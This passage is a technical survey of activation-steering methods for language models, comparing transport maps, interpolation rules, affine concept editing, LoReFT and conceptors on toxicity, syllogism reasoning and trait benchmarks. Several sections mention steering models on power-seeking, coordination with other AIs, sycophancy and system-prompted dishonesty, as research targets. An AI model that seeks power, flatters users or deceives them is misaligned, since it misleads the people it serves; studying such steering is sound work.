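TruthfulQA is a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Rodríguez and colleagues limited ITI-C to strengths that lowered MMLU scores no more than AcT did, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on toxicity.

On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0%, Mean-AcT to 25.1%, and ITI-C to 24.5%. On Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT raised it from 25.5% to 33.2%, Mean-AcT to 32.9%, and ITI-C to 30.1%. All three methods lowered MMLU by 1.3 to 1.7 points on Gemma2-2B and by about 0.6 points on Llama3-8B. Both AcT methods used λ = 1, and ITI-C used λ = 2.

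As with toxicity, an additive method achieved most of the gain over ITI-C, and the choice of layer mattered a great deal. AcT got its best results by editing every layer norm. At each of the other three kinds of site tested on Gemma2-2B, ITI-C was more accurate than Linear-AcT, for example scoring 24.5% against 21.9% at the feed-forward outputs. The fitted slope helped consistently at the layer norms, but by less than a percentage point on either model.

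### Letting coordinates move together

Linear-AcT adjusts each coordinate separately, multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. This leaves the correlation between any two coordinates unchanged, and more data can't fix that. If two coordinates rise together in toxic text but move in opposite directions in non-toxic text, Linear-AcT can give each one the right mean and spread and still produce combinations that never occur in non-toxic text.

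Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, use a map that can change correlations. They want to change a fact that a model has memorised, such as who holds an office, so that paraphrases and consequences of the fact change too. Their source is the model's final hidden activation on about a hundred paraphrases of the fact. The target comes from the same paraphrases with an added instruction that makes the unedited model give the new answer. The map is

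T(h) = Ah + b, with b = μ_t − Aμ_s

where μ_s and μ_t are the source and target means. The matrix A, computed from the two covariance matrices Σ_s and Σ_t, is

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

In one dimension this reduces to the ratio of the standard deviations. For Gaussian distributions, the map is the exact optimal transport map. SAKE applies the map only to prompts close enough to the paraphrases to count as being about the edited fact, and always applies it in full, equivalent to α = 1.

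As a control, Scialanga and colleagues added μ_t − μ_s instead of applying the map and kept everything else the same. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 2-7B, the model gave the new answer to the original question 98% of the time with the full map and 91% with addition. For paraphrases of the question, the figures were 82% and 41%. GPT2-XL showed a similar gap, 85% against 35%.

This is the strongest evidence in the AcT family for a target that depends on the input, because only the map differs. But Scialanga and colleagues added the difference of means only at a coefficient of 1. Mean-AcT worked best at 2.5, so a larger coefficient might have closed some of the gap. The full map's advantage also varied between models on questions that require combining the new fact with another, such as asking for the new president's son. On these questions, the full map scored 44% against 21% for the difference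 of means on Llama 2-7B, but only 50% against 48% on GPT2-XL.

A full covariance matrix is also large. For an activation with 4,000 coordinates, it has about 8 million distinct entries, compared with 8,000 numbers for Linear-AcT. A hundred sentences are too few to determine all these entries, so SAKE relies on regularisation to stabilise the estimate.

### Training all the layers at once

LinEAS, like Linear-AcT, maps each coordinate separately, but it fits the maps for all layers together. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) attribute Linear-AcT's errors to fitting one layer at a time, because a map that looks ideal at its own layer can cause problems in later layers. They instead train the maps by gradient descent to reduce a loss summed over all layers. To compute the loss at each layer, they sort the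 steered and target values of every coordinate and add up the squared differences.

The LinEAS experiments used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.0% to 0.7%, while ITI-C reached 1.2% and Linear-AcT 1.6%. Linear-AcT did worse than ITI-C on this model but better on the three others. On DeepSeek-7B, LinEAS and Linear-AcT roughly tied, at 2.3% and 2.2%. Fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

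Joint training also makes it possible to penalise each coordinate that the maps change. With a suitable penalty, LinEAS edited about 1% of the coordinates in Qwen-7B. Toxicity stayed about as low as when it edited nearly all of them, and perplexity and MMLU suffered less. Such sparse maps also combine better. When maps for two concepts were applied one after the other, both concepts appeared in 19% of Gemma2-2B's sentences with LinEAS and 1.3% with Linear-AcT, even though Linear-AcT was better at adding a single concept. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains the LinEAS maps together with a steering strength that depends on the input.

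### Which samples define the target

All of these maps depend on the quality of the sentences used to estimate them, yet they count a sentence that barely mentions a concept as much as one devoted to it. Dixon and colleagues weight each sentence by its influence, an estimate of how much training on it would make the model favour completions that express the concept. Sorting still pairs source and target values, but a heavily weighted sentence receives a larger share of the matches.

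With LinEAS, the weights reduced toxicity without changing MMLU accuracy. On a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the share of responses that a model judge classified as toxic fell from 11.5% to 9.7% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 8.3% to 7.3% on Gemma-2-2B. With Linear-AcT, toxicity on Gemma-2-2B fell from 9.8% to 5.9%, but MMLU accuracy dropped from 52% to 44%. On Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU accuracy fell to 28%, barely above chance.

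### More than one peak

A straight-line map also assumes that the values have a single peak. Toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, which might occupy separate regions of activation space. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) models each set of activations as several clusters. Its method, CHaRS, uses optimal transport to calculate how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster, which gives every source cluster its own displacement. CHaRS then moves an activation by a weighted mix of these displacements, giving more weight to nearer clusters. The paper reports less toxic text with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT.

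Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, shows that no matter how the plan matches the clusters, the displacements average out to the difference of means when each cluster is weighted by its size. This is because the plan uses up every source cluster and fills every target cluster, so the average start is the source mean and the average end is the target mean. CHaRS can therefore differ from additive steering only when an activation's weights differ from the clusters' relative sizes.

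Under the original protocol, CHaRS and Mean-AcT were statistically equivalent in both toxicity and perplexity in tests on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B at two strengths. Makarov also built a version of CHaRS with 32 clusters that relies much more on the nearest ones. At three times the normal strength, toxicity with this version was 37–39% lower than with the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61% lower on Granite, though perplexity was somewhat higher. A nearly constant map made from the same clusters also gave 14–30% lower toxicity than the difference of means, so part of the gain may come from finding a better single vector to add.

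## Targets predicted separately for each input

Transport maps match one set of activations to another without pairing individual texts. If researchers can write a matching target text for each input, they can instead train a network on the pairs to predict a separate target for each new input. Maraia and colleagues do this with syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), so that a language model judges an argument by its logic rather than its subject matter.

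### The content effect

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports the same tendency in language models.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the effect in Qwen2.5-32B. The model judged every valid argument correctly when the conclusion was true, but only 61% when it was false, as in "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." It judged 98% of invalid arguments correctly when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. The steering vectors for "valid" and "true" point in similar directions, with a cosine of roughly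 0.5 to 0.6, which may partly explain the effect. Adding the "true" vector can flip the model's verdict on validity.

### Training the Abstractors

The target is the activation at the last token of the argument's letter version ("All X need Y" for "All flowers need water"). Maraia and colleagues train a separate small network, which they call an Abstractor, to predict this target at each of five or six neighbouring layers near the middle of the model. Each Abstractor outputs a direction d (a vector of length 1) and a length m, and the predicted target is t = md.

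Maraia and colleagues use an argument's own letter version as the training target only if the model judges that version correctly, which the six models in the study do for between 83% and 94% of letter versions. Otherwise, they substitute the most similar correctly judged letter version with the same logical form and validity or, if there is none, with just the same validity. They also give each training example a counterexample, the most similar correctly judged letter argument with the opposite validity.

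Write t⁺ for the activation used as the target, d⁺ for its direction and d⁻ for the direction of the counterexample. Training minimises the average of

[1 − cos(d, d⁺)] + 0.75 max(0, cos(d, d⁻) − 0.2) + (m − ‖t⁺‖)²

The attraction term, in square brackets, is smallest when the prediction points the same way as the target. The repulsion term penalises a cosine above 0.2 between the prediction and the counterexample, and the magnitude term fits the length.

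Repulsion can push the prediction well past the real target. Suppose that d⁺ and d⁻ have a cosine of 0.95, which is plausible for activations that share a large offset. The direction that minimises the loss is then proportional to d⁺ − 0.75d⁻, and its cosine with d⁺ is 0.78. Training then pushes the prediction to exaggerate the difference between valid and invalid rather than copy the letter version's activation faithfully.

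### Steering in two passes

Because the target depends on the last token, the model has to process the argument twice. The first pass is an ordinary run, from which each Abstractor reads its layer's activation at the last token and computes a target. The second pass repeats the run and moves the activations toward these targets. If the argument starts at token s and ends at token n, the weight at token i is

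α_i = α(i − s)/(n − s)

Each steered layer then applies the interpolation rule with this weight and its own target.

Tokens before s, which hold the instructions, stay as they are. The last token gets the full weight α at every steered layer. Maraia and colleagues don't compare the rising weight with a constant one, so it is unclear how much the rise contributes.

### Results in ten languages

The English data consist of 2,780 arguments in 24 logical forms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Maraia and colleagues split them into three parts, trained the Abstractors on two and tested on the third, and averaged the results over the three choices of test part. They also tested the English-trained Abstractors on 960 arguments in each of nine other languages, which GPT-4o had translated.

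Their main measure, bias-penalised accuracy, combines correctness with the size of the content effect:

bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − gap)

The gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree (valid with a believable conclusion, or invalid with an unbelievable one) and arguments where they conflict. A model that is right on 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.2 and a score of 64. A model that always answers "valid" is right half the time on both kinds, so its gap is 0 and its score is 50.

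| Languages | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

These are averages over six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Mistral-7B gained the most in English, rising from 30.2 to 96.1. Its starting score was worse than guessing would give, because consistent bias lowers the score more than ignorance does. That probably also explains why the unsteered models scored higher in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu than in French or German, since a model that barely follows an argument can't be misled much by its content. In those three languages, steering raised Mistral-7B's score only from 47.6 to 53.0, still close to guessing.

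Maraia and colleagues tried ten weights from 0.1 to 1.0, plotted the accuracy for each type of argument in every language, and, for each model, kept the weight with the best English score. The best weights were around 0.4 to 0.6. They say they used a validation set to choose the weight but do not describe holding out any English data for it, so the English scores may be slightly optimistic.

At these weights, perplexity rose only slightly and by a similar amount in all languages, which is some evidence that Abstractors trained on English don't shift the model's handling of other languages toward English. The perplexity and MMLU tests both kept the Abstractors on for text unrelated to syllogisms. A user who turned them on only for logical arguments would avoid most of the damage to fluency and factual knowledge.

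### Fine-tuning and written reasoning

Maraia and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The fairest comparison covers three models on the same third of the English data:

| Model | Steering | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
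| Mistral-7B | 94.8 | 88.1 | 34.3 |

Steering roughly matches fine-tuning without changing the weights. Its large lead over chain of thought is less certain. Maraia and colleagues quote one failure in which the premises are "All cows are mammals" and "Some mammals are not birds", and the conclusion is "No birds are cows". The model called the argument valid on the grounds that birds are not mammals, which is true but isn't among the premises.

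Bertolazzi and colleagues found that written reasoning almost removed the bias. Their measure of the content effect equals the gap used in bias-penalised accuracy when the four types of argument count equally, so their results can be converted to that score. Qwen3-14B's accuracy of 96.7% and gap of 0.014 give a score of about 95, whereas Maraia and colleagues report 83.1 for the same model. The two studies used different arguments and prompts, and Maraia and colleagues asked for only a few sentences of reasoning, capped at 512 tokens, which may have lowered the model's score.

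### Additive steering on the same problem

Maraia and colleagues don't test an added steering vector in their main experiments or appendices, so their results show that an Abstractor with interpolation works, but not that it works better than addition.

They also don't separate the benefit of predicting a target for each input from the benefit of interpolating toward it. In *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025), a small network also reads an activation, but it predicts a vector to add for each input. This made a model that handles images and text safer and less likely to invent details than adding one fixed vector did. At a single token, the two designs are nearly interchangeable, since a network that predicts the target t could also predict t − h, its difference from the activation h. They differ across tokens because *Learning to Steer* adds the same vector to every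 token of the answer, while interpolation pulls all the argument's tokens toward one point.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim et al., 2025) tested additive steering on syllogisms with eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The steering vector is the mean activation on arguments the model judged correctly minus the mean on those it judged wrongly. The method multiplies this vector by a coefficient from −3 to 3 and adds it at the last token of the prompt. At the best coefficient, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6%. Gemma 2 9B became less biased, but its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.3%. Two of the eight models did not improve at any setting.

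The best coefficient was sometimes negative, meaning the model did better when steered away from the activations that had led to correct answers. Valentino and colleagues found that negative coefficients generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones raised it on invalid arguments. The vector seems to have largely shifted the model's answers between "valid" and "invalid".

K-CAST, a conditional steering method, chooses the steering direction separately for each input. It compares the current activation with stored activations from labelled training arguments, then steers toward "valid" or "invalid" according to the majority label among the nearest ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that had not responded to a fixed coefficient, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%.

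These figures are not directly comparable with the 97.0 for interpolation because the data, prompts and starting points differ. Valentino and colleagues also report each model's best coefficient from the sweep without mentioning separate validation data. The biggest obstacle is that the two papers measure bias differently. Valentino and colleagues average two differences in accuracy, one between believable and unbelievable conclusions and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal believability. By that measure, a model that always answers "valid" and a model that judges purely by belief both have a content effect of 50 points. The gap that Maraia and colleagues use is 0 for the first model and 100 points for the second.

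Bertolazzi and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3-14B, provide a closer comparison. They computed the mean activation when the model judges validity, subtracted the mean when it judges whether statements are true, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7% and the gap fell from 0.213 to 0.043. These figures convert to a rise in bias-penalised accuracy from about 68 to 93, compared with 72.3 to 97.8 for the Abstractors on the same model. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer from a sweep, which may have inflated the result, and the two studies used different arguments. Still, one fixed vector came close to a method that needs five or six trained networks and a second pass. Adding a vector helped Qwen2.5-32B less, shrinking the gap from 0.348 to 0.072 but leaving accuracy at about 82%.

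### Whether the target supplies the answer

The Abstractors are meant to remove a bias by making an argument about flowers look like an argument about letters. But Maraia and colleagues use validity labels to choose the training targets and counterexamples, so an Abstractor could also raise accuracy by learning to work out the right answer and write it into the activation.

If steering only removed the content, a steered model should do about as well on ordinary arguments as the same model does unsteered on letter versions. In English, all six models did better than that, by 4% to 17%. Mistral-7B judged 85% of the letter versions correctly, but about 97% of the ordinary arguments once steered. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the Abstractors reduce noise. A simpler explanation is the choice of targets, since whenever the model misjudged a letter version, training replaced that version with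 one that led to the right answer.

Maraia and colleagues also trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them. Accuracy was then about 100% in all the higher-resource languages, so the choice of target was enough to determine the answer. The label is easy to obtain from the unsteered model, since a classifier trained on its activations identified valid English arguments with about 95% accuracy.

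In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, the same group (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) first uses a classifier (a probe) to label each argument valid or invalid. They then steer either toward a target predicted from the argument, with α = 0.85, or toward the mean activation of correctly judged arguments with that label. They call the mean-based method additive, but its rule, h + α(mean − h), is interpolation. Because they set α = 1, the edit replaces the activation with one of the two means, chosen by the probe's label, and keeps no other information from the argument.

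| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Predicted target | Class mean | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7% | 82.0% | 89.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0% | 88.9% | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 51.2% | 87.4% | 91.7% |

The two fixed points beat the predicted targets in English on all four models, and on two others the study tested. When steered toward the class mean, the four models were reportedly right in 100% of the cases where the probe was right. That can't be exact for Gemma and Llama, because their overall accuracy is below the probe's, but the steered Qwen and Mistral models do little more than reproduce the probe's predictions. The class means also harmed fluency less. On English Wikipedia text, they raised Llama's perplexity from 6.35 to 6.56, while the predicted targets raised it to 9.39.

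Predicted targets failed on Llama, where accuracy was close to chance. A simple linear predictor did hardly better, which suggests that in Llama an argument's activation has no stable relation to the activation of its letter version. The later Abstractor study doesn't include a Llama model, so it is unknown whether that study's different training would solve the problem.

An Abstractor might also memorise which logical forms are valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on one part of a syllogism competition by extracting each argument's form and looking it up in a table of 24 valid ones. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also removes the content by rewriting and parsing the text, without changing activations. In the Abstractor study, the three parts of the data were balanced by validity but not separated by form. There were more than a hundred English arguments per form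 on average, so almost every form in the test data would also have appeared in training.

Success in other languages rules out reliance on memorised English wording, but not on a memorised link between an argument's form and its answer. A model may represent that form similarly in English and French, in which case a label read from the representation would work in both languages. Like the Abstractors' accuracy, the probe's falls mildly in higher-resource languages and steeply in low-resource ones.

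Supplying the answer is probably not the full explanation, because Bertolazzi and colleagues added the same vector for every argument and computed it without validity labels. The vector could shift the model's threshold for answering "valid", but it couldn't indicate which arguments were valid. The large gain on Qwen3-14B therefore suggests that the model already had most of the information it needed and that belief was interfering with its use.

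Two changes to the Abstractor experiment would help separate these explanations. Testing on logical forms absent from training would show how much the networks memorise. Training each Abstractor only on an argument's own letter version, whether right or wrong and without a counterexample, would show how much of the gain remains when the labels aren't used.

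## Moving only the position along a concept direction

Interpolating toward a fixed target changes everything an activation encodes, even when the aim is to change one thing. A narrower rule interpolates only the activation's position along a concept direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 in that direction, usually the difference between two class means (the mean activations with and without the concept) divided by its length. The dot product ⟨u, h⟩ is the activation's coordinate along u, and ⟨u, t − h⟩ is the gap between the target's coordinate and the activation's own. The rule closes a fraction α of that gap:

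h' = h + α⟨u, t − h⟩u

Everything at right angles to u stays the same. In the politeness example, u is (1, 0) and the target is (10, 5):

| Edit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | (8, 4) |
| Whole vector, α = 1 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) |
| One coordinate, α = 0.5 | (6, 6) | (9, 4) |
| One coordinate, α = 1 | (10, 6) | (10, 4) |

At α = 1, both texts reach a politeness of 10 and keep their own content values of 6 and 4. The target's content coordinate no longer affects the result, so the target is effectively a single number, its politeness.

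The restriction also makes the edit smaller. If u points along the difference of means, the average squared displacement falls from α²(D² + V) to α²(D² + V_u). Here D is again the distance between the means, V is the total variance of the source activations, and V_u is their variance along u, which is normally a small part of V.

The edit still shrinks the differences between texts along u, so at α = 1 every text is equally polite. In a real model, u also overlaps with the directions of other features, so the edit shifts those features too.

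### Measuring from a reference level

An older method, directional ablation, removes the component along u. It would move A to (0, 6) and B to (0, 4), even though ordinary texts in the example have an average politeness of 4. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose argue that zero is an arbitrary reference point, because typical activations lie far from it and most behaviours are usually present to some degree.

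Their method, affine concept editing, has three steps. Write m₊ and m₋ for the mean activations with and without the behaviour:

1. Remove the activation's component along m₊ − m₋.
2. Put back the component that m₋ has in that direction.
3. Add s(m₊ − m₋), where s is the chosen setting.

Both A and B get a politeness of 4 with s = 0, 7 with s = 0.5, and 10 with s = 1. The paper writes α for s, but s sets the target coordinate, not the interpolation weight. The rule always moves the coordinate all the way to that target, as an interpolation weight of 1 would. Setting s to 0 therefore still changes most activations, unlike a coefficient of 0 in additive steering.

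Marshall and colleagues call a method standardised if a given setting produces the same degree of the behaviour whatever the prompt. They tested this for refusal on ten open-weight models, using harmful and harmless requests and a model judge to identify refusals. A perfectly standardised method would give the same refusal rate for both kinds of request at each setting. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two rates were closer together with affine editing than with Contrastive Activation Addition, and results also improved on other models.

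However, standardisation was imperfect. The rates matched best at settings somewhat outside the range from 0 to 1, so an activation with the right average coordinate did not reliably produce the corresponding behaviour. LEACE, a more sophisticated way of erasing the concept, did not help in preliminary tests and often made the results worse.

The choice of reference level can also determine whether the text makes sense. On a recurrent RWKV model, directional ablation produced nonsense, while affine editing produced coherent text. Standardisation is not always desirable, though, because, as the paper acknowledges, someone who only wants to bias a model toward a behaviour may prefer that the prompt still influence that behaviour.

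### Naming a point between two means

Ogasawara and colleagues call their version parameterized steering and use a scale from −1 to 1. With p for the setting, the target and the rule are

t(p) = ((1 + p)/2)m₊ + ((1 − p)/2)m₋

h' = h + ⟨u, t(p) − h⟩u

In the example, setting p to −1, 0 and 1 gives a politeness of 4, 7 and 10. Substituting s = (1 + p)/2 turns the rule into affine concept editing, so the two papers describe the same rule on different scales. Because the rule sets the coordinate to a fixed value, applying it a second time changes nothing. In practice, Ogasawara and colleagues search for the most steerable interval and use its endpoints in place of the two means.

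They tested the method mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, using two-option questions about traits such as power-seeking. They mainly measured how much more strongly the model favoured the answer showing the trait. Parameterized steering changed this preference about as much as additive steering did, though additive steering had a wider range for a few traits. For a single trait, the benefit of parameterized steering is that its setting has a clearer meaning.

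### Leaving some activations alone

Setting a coordinate still pulls back activations that already exceed the target. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid this by steering only tokens below a threshold, the boundary a classifier draws between the two classes. One of their rules moves each of these tokens to a fixed target coordinate. The other reflects the token across the threshold, so at full strength a token 3 units below ends up 3 units above. Tokens further from the desired behaviour therefore get a larger correction.

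The experiments used system prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive. The mirror rule, the fixed-target rule and ordinary addition all substantially restored honesty and compassion. Addition lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of general answer quality, and it caused the most repetition in long conversations. The mirror rule preserved ability best. The fixed-target rule reduced Llama's ability when steering toward honesty, because activations for neutral text were often around or below the threshold and were corrected unnecessarily.

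This supports correcting tokens selectively, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of setting a coordinate. Both new rules set the coordinate instead of adding a fixed vector, but they also skip some tokens. Adding a fixed vector only to tokens below the threshold would have separated the two effects.

### Separating correlated traits

Interference is a bigger problem when steering two traits at once. In Llama 2, the directions for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AIs have a cosine of 0.87, so moving an activation 10 units along one moves its coordinate along the other by 8.7. With addition, the two edits reinforce or cancel each other, but with parameterized steering the second partly overwrites the first, so the result depends on the order of the edits.

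Ogasawara and colleagues respond by orthogonalising the traits. They write the activation's component in the plane of the two directions as c₁u₁ + c₂u₂, then set c₁ and c₂ instead of the dot products with u₁ and u₂. Changing c₁ doesn't change c₂, so the order of the edits no longer matters. The part of the activation outside the plane stays the same.

The motivating case is a therapy assistant that should be warm without being sycophantic (agreeing with whatever the patient says). The table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama 2 preferred the answer showing each trait.

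| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy, by addition | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth, by addition | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by addition with orthogonalised traits | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting orthogonalised coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Orthogonalisation accounts for 12 of the 13 points of warmth gained over plain addition, and setting the coordinates accounts for only 1. Even the best version left the model less warm than it was without steering.

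It is unclear where the 12 points came from. Under the paper's formulas, adding an amount to c₁ moves the activation by that amount along u₁, just as ordinary addition does, so the change of coordinates alone should not affect additive steering. However, an appendix describes orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which would change the edit.

In other experiments, however, parameterized steering produced most or all of the gain over addition even without orthogonalisation. For strongly correlated pairs of traits, Ogasawara and colleagues varied one trait from −1 to 1 while holding the other fixed, and measured the range of the first trait's answer score. With the second trait at −1, the average range was 1.55 for addition and 3.22 for parameterized steering, with or without orthogonalisation. With the second trait at 1, it was 1.79 for addition, 3.04 for plain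 parameterized steering and 3.51 for the orthogonalised version.

The results were very different for written replies, which GPT-5-mini graded from 0 to 10. Plain parameterized steering had almost no effect, with average ranges of 0.09 and 0.16. The orthogonalised version reached 2.24 and 3.29, compared with 1.95 and 2.79 for addition. This test is more important because replies are closer to what a user sees than scores for answer letters, and here the orthogonalised version had only a modest advantage over addition. On Qwen3-8B, where the study again used answer scores, orthogonalised parameterized steering had a wider range than addition with the second trait at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but a narrower one with it at 1 (0.38 against 0.62).

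Orthogonalisation also reduces interference between traits less than its name suggests. On Llama 2, when one trait's strength was changed under addition, the other trait's score varied with an average standard deviation of 1.51. Under plain parameterized steering, this figure was 0.98 for a trait set first and 0.36 for one set last. With orthogonalisation it was 0.83 in either order, so interference fell for the trait set first but rose for the one set last.

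### Several coordinates with a learned target

Some changes may need more than one direction. LoReFT, a method from *ReFT* (2024), replaces r coordinates at once:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along them, Wh + b gives the target coordinates, and Rᵀ maps the difference back to the activation's full dimension. Training on task examples fits R, W and b, while the model's own weights stay fixed. With r = 1 and W = 0, this is the one-coordinate rule at α = 1 with target b. When W is nonzero, the target depends on the input.

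The formula adapts a form of activation patching that gets the target coordinates by running the model on another text. LoReFT instead trains a function to compute these coordinates, which makes it closer to fine-tuning than to steering with a difference of means.

On eight commonsense reasoning tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% with LoReFT and 74.7% with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. LoReFT trained about a twenty-seventh as many parameters. LoReFT did worse on four sets of arithmetic problems where the model writes out its reasoning, scoring 42.6% to LoRA's 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that the edit's influence weakens as the solution gets longer, since LoReFT changes activations only at some of the prompt's tokens.

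A simpler variant called DiReFT does not subtract the current coordinates or require directions at right angles:

h' = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT adds a learned vector that depends on the input. It scored 79.0% on commonsense and 40.6% on arithmetic, slightly below LoReFT. DiReFT can make every edit that LoReFT can, because choosing W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R makes the two identical. LoReFT's advantage must therefore come from how well training works under each form.

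A few directions are often enough to steer a model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats LoReFT with four directions as a competitive baseline on AxBench. This version of LoReFT has roughly eight times as many parameters as a single steering vector.

### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions of an activation and shrinks others, depending on how strongly a set of example activations uses them. Let S be the average of hhᵀ over the examples, which records how large the coordinates are and how they vary together. The conceptor is

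C = S(S + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and the aperture a controls how much gets through. Along a principal direction in which the examples have an average squared coordinate of σ, C keeps a fraction σ/(σ + a⁻²). With a = 1, it keeps 90% of a direction with σ = 9 and 10% of one with σ = 1/9. An ordinary projection would keep all or nothing, so a conceptor is a "soft" projection.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) replace h with βCh, where C is the conceptor and β sets the overall scale. They used this to make the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J perform simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital. On that task, the conceptor reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 32.0% when they added the mean activation from examples of the task. Subtracting the general mean first, as Jorgensen and colleagues recommend, raised addition to 63.9%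 and the conceptor to 85.3%, narrowing the conceptor's lead from about 50 points to about 21.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, also interpolate between the activation and its filtered version:

h' = (1 − β)h + βCh

Here β is the interpolation weight and Ch is the target. A configuration (a choice of layer, strength and other settings) counted as degenerate if its replies averaged more than twice the normal length, which usually meant repetitive text. The share of degenerate configurations was 13% for interpolation, 38% for replacing h with βCh, 58% for adding a mean activation, and 30% for adding a difference of means.

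Interpolation was safer partly because it had a weaker effect. For sentiment, the median configuration outscored the unsteered model on only 40% of prompts, compared with 52% for replacement, although the best configurations were nearly equal at 80% and 82%. The additive baseline subtracted the mean for random sentences from a mean that pooled positive and negative text, so it did not point toward either sentiment. We can therefore infer little from these results about the usual vector, which subtracts the mean for negative text from the mean for positive text.

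A further difficulty is that these edits combine a matrix with plain scaling. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, separated the two in an edit meant to suppress a trait. With m for the mean activation when the trait is present, the edit is

h' = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

The factor I − C shrinks deviations from the mean m in the directions the trait's examples use most. But at β = 2 and the aperture used, C was so weak that the whole edit enlarged deviations in every direction, by a factor of at least 1.66. Without C, the edit becomes h' = 2h − m, which is the basic interpolation rule with α = −1 and moves the activation directly away from m.

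Across 12 combinations of model and trait, keeping the matrix changed the average trait score by between −4.75 and 5.25 points out of 100, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The wording differed in 285 of 480 pairs of replies, but keeping the matrix did not consistently improve suppression of the trait. The matrix contributed little to the edit at this aperture, at most 7.8% of the control's displacement. A larger aperture would give it more influence, but Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate replies with one. Their result shows why a conceptor also needs to be compared with scaling alone, though it doesn't overturn the earlier findings, which concern a different edit.

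### Whether one direction is enough

In principle, changing activations along one direction is enough to defeat any linear classifier. Setting the coordinate along the difference of class means to the same value for every activation makes the two means equal, which leaves a linear classifier nothing to use. This holds exactly only for the activations used to compute the means. When Razdan and Balamurugan erased one direction with LEACE and trained a new classifier, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 89.3% to 66.3%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing a random direction did not change accuracy.

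Some of that remaining accuracy may come from a poorly estimated direction, since each eraser was fitted to only 120 activations with thousands of coordinates each. Removing 20 directions with another method still left accuracy at 66.9%.

A direction can still control behaviour without capturing everything a classifier could detect. Herbster and colleagues derived their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model either admits or conceals a mistake. Steering along it with the fixed-target rule raised Llama's score on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a social deduction game, steering only the impostors toward honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%. The direction also worked on a copy of the model that fine-tuning had made less honest. These results are strong evidence that one direction can influence many forms of honesty, though Herbster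 and colleagues caution that other behaviours may need several directions.

Steering in several dimensions helps most when the concept is spread across them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that conceptors had the largest advantage at layers where the concept covered many directions, and that additive steering matched them where one direction dominated. A single coordinate can also follow a curve, like the one learned in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

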